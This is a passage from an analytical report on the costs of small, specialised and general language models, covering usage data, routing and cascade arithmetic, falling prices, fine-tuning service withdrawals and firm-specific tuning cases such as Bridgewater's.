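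The size classes also leave out closed models, which still handled about two-thirds of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025. Nagle and Yue analysed five months of OpenRouter data and found that closed models accounted for nearly 80% of tokens and 96% of revenue, according to MIT Sloan. Closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, eight times as much as open ones. Some of the cheaper closed models may well be small, but outsiders cannot tell.

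Little of the visible work looks like invoice processing. Role-play made up more than half of open-weight tokens. Across all models, programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% by November, while translation and legal work stayed small. But these categories describe only the subject of a request, so they can hide narrow tasks. For example, the study counts a coding agent's request to summarise a test log as programming, even though the task is narrow.

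Counting tokens also gives long requests more weight. Programming requests often had more than 20,000 input tokens, and one that long counts as much as about 13 invoices.

### Price and demand

Aubakirova and colleagues also compared each model's price with how much it was used. Along their trend line, a model that costs 10% less is used only 0.5% to 0.7% more, so a model at half the price would be used 3% to 5% more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 38 times as much per token as Qwen 2 7B Instruct, a small model, but processed about 9,000 times as many tokens.

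The paper concludes that demand responds only weakly to price. But the line compares different models, and the expensive ones are usually better, which hides part of the effect of price. It therefore cannot predict what would happen if one model became cheaper and stayed just as good. For narrow work, several models may be good enough, and then price is the main difference between them.

### Models that OpenRouter cannot see

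In *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, Mozilla.ai objects that people often run small models on their own computers, with programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, so this use never reaches OpenRouter. It thinks small models are probably common for on-device translation, focused summaries and local data processing. Mozilla.ai offers a platform that tracks such use, but the article gives no figures from it.

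Aubakirova and colleagues accept this point. They write that total use of small models may have grown even as their share on OpenRouter fell.

OpenRouter's data also leaves out companies that run large models privately. David Abitbol of the financial company Revolut said in October that it uses 56 B200 GPUs to run GLM 5.3, a large Chinese open-weight model, for its engineers (AI Engineer's *Shipping like a startup, regulated like a bank* (2026) summarises the talk). GLM 5.3 is now the default there, with commercial models for exceptions. Including private use would therefore raise the count for small models, but nobody knows whether it would raise their share.

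### Cheap models and small models

More recent OpenRouter data suggests that most users do not need the best model. The investor Tunguz calculated in 2026 that 84% of tokens went to models that were not state of the art. The six models that produced most of those tokens offered about 77% of the best models' performance at 2.5% of the cost of Claude Fable 5.

Lindy, an AI assistant company that Tunguz quotes in another article, moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek V4. It expects to save millions of dollars and reported better results on many of its main uses. But even the Flash version of V4 is a large model.

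In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise, which the chairs consider a security risk. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Cursor's Composer 2 is a very large model, so the report is evidence of demand for cheap, adaptable models of any size.

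Airbnb also uses much smaller models. *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, by Gibson and Elmalaha, describes a fine-tuned model with 2 billion effective parameters that checks whether content breaks the company's rules on pricing and payment. On 10,000 test examples, it matched the leading commercial models at about 1% of their cost.

The task is as narrow as invoice reading and much more frequent. Airbnb calls the model thousands of times a minute and needs each answer within 200 milliseconds. Even 2,000 calls a minute would come to 86 million a month, enough to keep a private GPU busy. The model scores each case, so Airbnb can choose how many harmless posts it will block in order to catch more violations. Gibson and Elmalaha say that untuned small models often miss the distinctions that matter here.

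### Replaceable calls in three agents

In an agent, the unit of work is a single model call. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* estimates that small models could take over 40% to 70% of these calls, based on three open-source agents.

| Agent | What it does | Work for a small model | Work for a large model | Replaceable calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | imitates a software company | routine code, documents from templates | system design, planning, debugging | 60% |
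| Open Operator | automates workflows | simple commands, messages from templates | multi-step reasoning, long conversations | 40% |
| Cradle | operates software from screenshots | repetitive actions, learned click sequences | changing screens, unexpected errors | 70% |

Belcak and colleagues listed the tasks each agent uses its model for and judged which of them a small model could handle. Their percentages are estimates, not measurements from agents that had switched to small models.

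The savings from moving calls to small models depend on how many tokens those calls use. Suppose small models take over 60% of an agent's calls at a tenth of the price per token. If those calls use 60% of the tokens, the bill falls by 54%. If they are mostly short and use 30% of the tokens, it falls by 27%.

Small losses of accuracy also add up over many calls. If an agent makes ten calls, each right 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils the task, it succeeds 90% of the time. If small models that are right 97% of the time take over six of the calls, it succeeds 80% of the time. The loss may be smaller in practice because real agents can recover from some mistakes, so a company has to test the whole task as well as each call.

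### Small models with tools

Belcak and colleagues expect tools to make up for some of a small model's weaknesses. Wang and Brorsson (2026), in *Rethinking Scale*, tested this on 27 open-weight models without fine-tuning, almost all below 10 billion parameters. The models worked on 50 examples from each of 20 financial datasets, covering eight kinds of task, including sentiment analysis, question answering and bankruptcy prediction.

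Each model worked in three ways. It answered directly, worked as a single agent with a calculator, Wikipedia and web search, or acted as a supervisor that passed the task to one of three specialist agents. The supervisor and specialists all ran on the same small model.

| | Direct answer | One agent with tools | Supervisor and specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 99.7% | 79.9% | 72.0% |
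| Quality gain over direct answer | 0 | 4.85 | 0.36 |
| Tokens per task | 2,356 | 8,040 | 14,618 |
| Average time | 12.4 seconds | 23.3 seconds | 22.8 seconds |

Tools improved the answers, but the agent failed to return a valid answer on a fifth of tasks, often because it ran out of context. Adding a supervisor removed most of the gain. Supervisors sometimes failed to hand the task over, or got stuck doing so. Wang and Brorsson report that the supervisor setup used 71% less energy per token than answering directly, but so many more tokens that energy per task rose by roughly three-quarters.

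Direct answers remained competitive on sentiment analysis, classification and finding names in text. The single agent did better on question answering and summaries. The supervisor did best on bankruptcy prediction, though often by a small margin.

The study includes no large model for comparison, so it does not show how much work a small model could take over. It does suggest that extraction and sorting are the safest work to move, and that a small model should not hand out the tasks. Wang and Brorsson advise developers to fall back on a direct answer when an agent gets stuck on a task. A company could also send the task to a larger model.

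### Routers and cascades

A router chooses a model before any model has answered, while a cascade tries the small model first and passes the request to the large one if the answer looks doubtful. The cascade's decision can be based on an actual answer, but every escalated request incurs the cost of running both models.

Let c_S be the cost of a task on the small model, c_G the cost on the general one, and e the escalation rate, the share of tasks that the cascade passes on. A task that stops at the small model costs c_S, and an escalated one costs c_S + c_G. The average is

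(1 − e) × c_S + e × (c_S + c_G) = c_S + e × c_G

This is less than c_G, the cost of sending everything to the general model, only if

e < 1 − c_S / c_G

Suppose the invoice company puts GPT-6.2 Sol, at $3,800 per million invoices, in front of Claude Opus 5.5, at $7,600. If a fifth of the invoices escalate, a million cost $3,800 + 0.2 × $7,600 = $5,320, 30% less than with Opus alone. The cascade breaks even when half escalate and costs more above that. With Claude Haiku 5.5 in front of Claude Fable 5.2, which costs 80 times as much, the cascade saves money until almost 99% escalate.

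The cascade also needs a way to spot doubtful answers. It can ask the small model the same question several times and escalate if the answers differ. *Inference-Time Distillation* (Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues) uses such cascades, along with worked examples in the prompt, to lower the cost of agents without fine-tuning. Asking three times raises the cost to 3 × c_S + e × c_G. Three calls to Sol cost more than one to Opus, so the method saves money only when the small model is much cheaper than the large one.

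The formula also counts only the cost of the models. Suppose Sol misreads 10% of invoices, and the check catches 80% of those but also flags 12% of the correct ones. About 19% of invoices escalate, and the bill is roughly $5,200, $2,400 less than Opus alone. But 20,000 misread invoices in every million pass the check. If Opus misreads 1%, the cascade leaves about 12,000 more mistakes than Opus alone, and correcting them at $0.50 each costs $6,000, more than the cascade saves.

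### What routers have achieved

FrugalGPT (Chen et al., 2023) introduced a cascade to cut the cost of language models. RouteLLM (Ong et al.) later used people's preferences between answers to train a router that chooses between a strong and a weak model.

Results from 2026 are less encouraging. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routing methods across 33 models and more than 400,000 examples. Most methods performed about the same, and several recent ones, including widely used commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. The pool usually contained a model that could answer, but every method fell far short of an ideal router that always picks such a model.

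*The Routing Plateau* (2026) cites similar findings. Trained routers tend to send most requests to a few models, and a simple method that looks up similar past requests can do as well as more complicated ones.

Part of the difficulty is deciding which answers are right. Developers often have a language model grade the answers they use to train a router. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) found that such grades differed systematically from the known answers on tests of general and medical knowledge. A router trained on those grades would learn the grader's mistakes. The paper recommends identifying the subject of a request before choosing a model. It also cites a saving of about 30% for Amazon's commercial router, which chooses between models of the same family.

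Prompt caching can cancel the savings from routing in long conversations. Cursor, which has its own router, warns that a router's figures probably overstate the savings if they ignore the cache. With caching, the median coding-agent request that Quilici and colleagues recorded costs about 10 cents on Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Sonnet 5.5's list price is a quarter of Fable's, but if the router switches to it mid-session, Sonnet has to read all 88,000 input tokens afresh, which costs about 18 cents. The switch saves money only if Sonnet then handles several steps of the conversation.

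### Sorting work by step

A company that knows the steps of its process can test several models on each step and assign one in advance, so it does not have to guess how hard each request is.

*FlowCompile* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) automates this. A workflow with five steps, each with a choice of five models and four limits on reasoning length, has 3.2 million possible combinations, too many to test. So the system measures each option on each step separately, then estimates the accuracy and speed of whole workflows. For a step that runs only when an earlier one fails, it adds the second step's time multiplied by the first step's failure rate, which is the cascade formula with time in place of money. The chosen workflows kept strong accuracy and were up to 6.4 times faster than the alternatives, which included routers. The method needs a set of tasks with known answers, and it does not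 suit agents that decide their steps as they go.

Coding agents decide their own steps, but their work still falls into recognisable phases. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to many model providers, is testing a router that chooses a model based on what the agent is doing. Most turns are spent reading files, searching and running tests, which a cheaper model can handle, while the router sends edits to a stronger one. It also has to account for the cost of losing the cache each time it switches models.

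A large model can also divide up the work itself. Splunk's *How to Reduce Agent Cost by Model Routing* describes a test of two ways to pair a large hosted model with a small local one. When the two exchanged messages over several turns, the cost of the large model fell 30-fold, but quality fell to 87% of what the large model achieved alone. When the large model instead split the problem into small subtasks for the local model, its cost fell 5.7-fold and quality was 97.9% of what it achieved alone. These savings don't include the cost of running the local model.

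### A banking test

*Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, O'Reilly, 4 December 2026) reports a test on a banking benchmark. Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model because the same prompt can lead different models to make different mistakes. One version also sent difficult situations to a larger model. Nambiar measured success at three budget levels, on tasks not used in development, and counted the inference cost of the whole task.

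The 7% excludes developer time, including time spent finding each model's mistakes and rewriting its instructions. A company that spends $2,000 a month on the leading model would save $1,860, enough to pay for about 12 hours of work a month at $150 an hour. One that spends $200 a month would save enough for just over an hour.

The method also requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. A benchmark comes with one, but a bank may not learn that its software misunderstood a customer until the customer complains. The invoice company has an easier time because it can check many of the totals against purchase orders.

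Banks may face further costs. Evident's *Why cheap AI ain't cheap* points out that the large AI companies send engineers to help customers clean up their data and satisfy regulators. A bank that switches to an open-weight model has to do more of that work itself, and the inference bill doesn't include the cost.

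## How long a specialised model stays worth having

A company that replaces a general model with a cheaper specialised one pays for the change once and expects to save money every month afterwards. But general models get cheaper, and each fall in price shrinks the saving. The specialised model may also need retraining, or its provider may withdraw it.

### Adding time to the break-even sum

The fixed break-even formula assumes that prices never change. Suppose instead that the price of a general model good enough for the job falls k-fold every year. If the company would pay G dollars for it this month, the monthly bill after t months is

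G × e^(−λt), where λ = ln(k) / 12

Let R be the monthly cost of running the specialised model. Adding up the difference between the two bills over T months gives

total saving = G × (1 − e^(−λT)) / λ − R × T

The saving stops growing when the general model's bill has fallen to R, which happens after ln(G/R) / λ months. Putting that time into the formula gives the most that the company can ever save:

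(G − R − R × ln(G/R)) / λ

If the set-up cost F is higher than this limit, the project never pays for itself. Even if the specialised model cost nothing to run, the limit would be G / λ, which is about seven and a half months of the present bill if prices fall five-fold every year.

Suppose the invoice company now pays $7,600 a month to read a million invoices with Claude Opus 5.5. A distilled model costs $10,070 to set up and $3,030 a month to run ($2,030 for an H100 and $1,000 for maintenance).

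| Yearly fall in the general model's price | Specialised model is cheaper for | Most it can save before set-up | Set-up repaid after |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | always | no limit | 2.2 months |
| 1.7-fold | 21 months | $40,300 | 2.4 months |
| 5-fold | 7 months | $13,300 | 3.2 months |
| 10-fold | 5 months | $9,300 | never |

At the five-fold rate, the project makes a profit of about $3,200 if the company switches back to a general model after seven months, but loses about $1,100 if it keeps the specialised model for a full year.

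The result is worse if the company starts from a cheaper general model. GPT-6.2 Sol reads the same invoices for $3,800 a month, so the specialised model saves $770 a month at first and repays its set-up cost in 13 months if prices stay the same. If prices fall even 1.7-fold a year, it saves only $1,900 in total and never repays that cost.

R could also fall as chips improve, but GPU rents rose in early 2026, staff time does not get cheaper, and a company that needs a GPU all month cannot rent less than one. A company that pays by the token for a tuned model is better off, because the price it pays may fall along with the general model's.

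### Which prices are falling

The five-fold rate comes from an MIT study, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). *The Price of Progress* combines prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on a test to calculate the cost of reaching a given score. Among models that offered the best score for their price, that cost fell five- to ten-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the estimate was 5.3-fold, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5. In the invoice example, a rate at the top of that interval turns the profit into a loss.

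Epoch AI had found much faster price falls in data up to early 2025, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the test and the score. It measured the price per token, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of the whole test. Newer models often use more tokens to reason, so the cost of a test can fall more slowly than the price per token. Epoch AI also warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

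The best models have become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that running whichever model held the record on a test cost 3 to 18 times more each year, because the record holders were larger and reasoned for longer. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found no steady fall in the list prices of flagship models. Prices halved every 1.55 years in the middle tier and every 1.10 years in the cheapest, but these trends fit the data loosely. Du sorted models into tiers by price, so a flagship model that became cheap enough would have left its tier instead of lowering the average.

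A company that uses a model to read invoices has a fixed task, so it benefits as cheaper models reach the standard it needs. But customers compare a coding assistant with the best one on sale, so its maker may have to keep paying for the most expensive general models. In that case, a specialised model stays attractive for longer, provided the maker keeps improving it.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that prices fell most slowly for the weakest models, at 1.7-fold a year, compared with 31-fold for the strongest group. The price of reading invoices fell faster than 1.7-fold in 2026, even though cheap models could already do the task. GPT-5.6 Luna would have cost $1,980 for a million invoices before its price cut on 30 July and $396 afterwards, at the prices in OpenAI's announcement. Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, costs $190. Because this ten-fold fall took only months, and most of it happened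 overnight, the smooth curve in the formula is only an approximation. A company that had set up a private model in June to avoid Luna's old price would not have had time to recover the money.

OpenAI also said in July that Luna matched the best models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost per task. This implies that the cost of that level of performance fell 17-fold in a year, though OpenAI chose the comparison.

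The prices companies actually pay have fallen less. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports data from the spending platform Ramp, whose American customers paid $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents by September. Part of that 41% fall came from customers moving to simpler models, so it does not measure the change in price for a fixed level of ability.

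A company gets most of these savings only by changing models because, according to Gundlach and colleagues, providers of closed models rarely change the price of an existing one. So the company has to test each new model on its own documents, which takes staff time but costs far less than training a model.

### Tuned models that the provider can withdraw

A company that rents a tuned model faces another limit on its useful life. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages:

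- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run fine-tuning could not start.
- From 2 July, organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days could not train new ones.
- After 6 January 2027, nobody can start a new training job.

Existing tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models, which happens on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI's price list offers training only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and a model trained on the last day that training is available will normally work for eight days. OpenAI announced these retirements three months ahead, although its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model.

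OpenAI's retirement page gives no reason for closing the service, but *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email that OpenAI sent to developers. In it, OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that it therefore sees fewer uses that need fine-tuning. Its prices are consistent with this, since GPT-6 Luna is far cheaper than a tuned GPT-4.1 mini. In a thread on the company's forum, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer guessed that OpenAI was short of GPUs, which could also be true.

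Google Cloud still offers tuning for Gemini models and recommends it for tasks such as classification and extracting names or figures from text. But a tunable replacement may not be ready when a base model retires. In April 2026, a customer whose live service used tuned copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro asked on Google's developer forum how to plan for that model's shutdown on 17 June (*When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*). Google did not yet allow tuning of any Gemini 3 model.

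Anthropic's customers can tune Claude through Amazon Bedrock, which AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described as the only fully managed service for doing so. In July 2026, AWS still listed Claude 3 Haiku as tunable, more than two years after Anthropic released it. Anthropic's current small model is Claude Haiku 5.5.

No provider can withdraw an open-weight model that a company has already downloaded. DeepSeek retired V4-Flash from its own API, but anyone with a copy of the weights can still run it. If a hosting service drops the base model, the company can move its adapter and the base weights to another host or to its own GPU. It has to keep both files because the adapter only works with the exact model it was trained on. It also has to keep the server software secure and working, which a rented service would do for it.

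### Upkeep

A specialised model can become less accurate even if the company keeps its weights, because the documents it processes change. Suppliers redesign their invoices, new suppliers appear, and the company starts buying from countries with different date formats. Patel and colleagues' cheque model, which was trained only on cheques dated 2024, illustrates this risk. A general model may also misread new layouts, but it was trained on a much wider range of documents.

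Staff have to keep checking answers by hand to notice such a decline. Suppose they check 200 new invoices a month. If the model normally gets 98% right, they should find about four mistakes. If accuracy falls to 93%, they should find about 14, which is hard to miss. A fall to 97% would add only two, which could easily be chance, yet it would mean 10,000 more errors in a million invoices.

A company also has to relabel its training examples and retrain the model when its needs change, for example when it wants an extra field. If it no longer has the old examples, it has to label new ones.

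New base models also create work for the owner of a tuned model. tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* compares a tuned model to a private copy of someone else's software, whose owner has to decide what to do each time the original improves. The owner of a tuned model can retrain on the new base, stay on the old base, or drop the tuned model and write a prompt for the new general one.

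At the prices used for the first round of distillation, checking 200 invoices a month costs $400. Retraining once a year with 30 hours of engineering costs about $4,570, including $70 for computing. Together they cost about $780 a month, which is most of the $1,000 that Patel and colleagues set aside for maintenance and leaves little for server faults.

The blog recommends comparing the old tuned model with the newest general model with a good prompt. In its illustration, a lead of 15 percentage points over last year's model might shrink to three against this year's. At 10,000 invoices a month and $0.50 to correct each mistake, a 15-point lead is worth $750 a month, just short of the $780 for upkeep, and a three-point lead is worth $150. At a million invoices, even the three-point lead is worth $15,000 a month.

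This may explain why fine-tuning is becoming concentrated among companies with a lot of traffic. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes monitoring tools for AI, as saying that a few companies such as Cursor and Cognition train more than ever, with their own teams and GPUs, while everyone else improves the prompts, tools and tests around a general model.

### Models for a whole profession

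Companies have often trained a model for an entire field, only for a later general model to outperform it. Bloomberg, the financial data company, released BloombergGPT in March 2023. According to the blog youngju.dev (2026), the model had 50 billion parameters, and its release persuaded much of the industry that general models could not handle financial vocabulary. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month, and researchers who compared the two later that year found GPT-4 better on most public financial tests. Those tests could not show which model was better at Bloomberg's internal work. Because Bloomberg had trained its model from scratch, it could not simply move the specialisation to a stronger base model.

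Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, had a similar experience with its tuned legal model. Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all beat it on BigLaw Bench, a test of legal work. Harvey dropped the model and sent customers' work to general models.

Harvey tried again in August 2026 with Tenet, which it built by further training Kimi K3, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3's weights only in July, so Harvey specialised a new base model within weeks and could presumably do the same with the next one. Tenet is too new to show whether it will last longer than Harvey's earlier model. General providers are also competing for the same customers, and OpenAI lists a version of GPT-6.2 Astra configured for law at the same price as the ordinary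 one.

Forrester, a research firm, sees a wider move towards specialised models. Thomson Reuters and the insurer Travelers have also released models tuned on their own data, while Databricks and ServiceNow have stopped developing their more general models. Forrester's examples show that companies are willing to invest in specialised models again, but not that the models will keep a lead.

### Tuning on one firm's judgement

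A newer argument is that a model tuned on one firm's private knowledge will last longer than one tuned for a whole profession. *Small but mighty* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of a Financial Times article, explains that later general models learn more about law or finance from public text, but cannot learn how a particular firm makes decisions if the firm never publishes how it does so.

The article's examples are a hedge fund's model for sorting documents and a version of Kimi K2.6 tuned for legal work, which matched a leading model at an eleventh of the cost. The legal model is weaker support for the argument, because CMS describes it as tuned for law in general. Harvey has also worked on a narrower version, training open models on the way individual law firms work, as Artificial Lawyer reports in *Harvey Trains Open Source Models To Encode Law Firm Workflows* (2026).

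The hedge fund Bridgewater published its results with Thinking Machines in June 2026. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes six tasks, such as deciding whether a news article matters to an investment professional or where the standard text in an email begins. Bridgewater's investors found these decisions easy to make but hard to explain.

General models agreed with Bridgewater's investors about half the time when the prompt only stated the task. Prompts written by experts raised agreement to the mid-70s, and automatic methods for improving prompts did not raise it further. The best general model, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* names as GPT-5.5, reached 78.2%. The investors wanted at least 80% before relying on a system daily.

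The team then trained Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, in several steps:

1. People without financial expertise labelled the training documents, and many of the labels were wrong.
2. The team trained a model on these labels and had it label the same documents again.
3. Bridgewater's experts reviewed only the documents where the model disagreed with the original label.
4. The team trained the final model on the corrected labels, using reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, and tested it on documents kept out of training.

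The final model reached 84.7%, making about 30% fewer mistakes than GPT-5.5, and cost 13.8 times less per task. It is specialised but not small, since its base model has 235 billion parameters.

The tuning was also difficult. A standard reinforcement learning method reached only 73.5%, below GPT-5.5 with a good prompt. The team made three changes to the training, and leaving out any one of them also put the model below GPT-5.5. A company without that expertise might pay for tuning and end up with a worse model than the general one it already had.

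The study offers one piece of evidence on how long the lead might last. GPT-5.4 cost 43% more than GPT-5.2 on these tasks but was only marginally more accurate, as one would expect if the missing information is in the investors' heads. But the two models are closely related, and OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 models. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the firms ran the test themselves and both have an interest in the result. Thinking Machines sells the training service that Bridgewater used.

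The cost advantage will probably fade sooner than the accuracy advantage. If a general model's price for the same work fell five-fold a year and Bridgewater's costs stayed the same, the 13.8-fold gap would close in about 20 months. The accuracy advantage could last as long as the investors' judgement stays private, but their judgement changes with markets, so they would have to keep labelling documents. CMS asks whether employees will want to help train a system that might replace them. Without their help, the model would become out of date.

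### Testing whether the lead lasts

Bridgewater and Thinking Machines could test their argument by running the same six tasks on each new general model and publishing all the results, including those where their own model does worse. The general models' prompts should include several hundred of the expert-labelled examples as well as written instructions, because a firm can also share private knowledge with a general model that way, and prompt caching makes long prompts cheap. If GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 reached 85% with such a prompt, firm-level tuning would have lost its accuracy advantage on these tasks within six months. If several generations of general models stayed near 78%, the argument would be much stronger.

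Each test also needs new documents. A model tuned in 2026 should be tested on documents from 2027, newly labelled by the investors, and the comparison should include a copy retrained on a newer base model. That would show whether the tuned model's lead lasts without further spending or the firm has to keep paying to maintain it.

For ordinary business tasks, the most useful evidence would be a record of how many of the tuned models that companies deployed in 2024 and 2025 are still running, how often the companies retrained them, and what replaced the others. Hosting services could publish much of this without revealing what any customer's model does.
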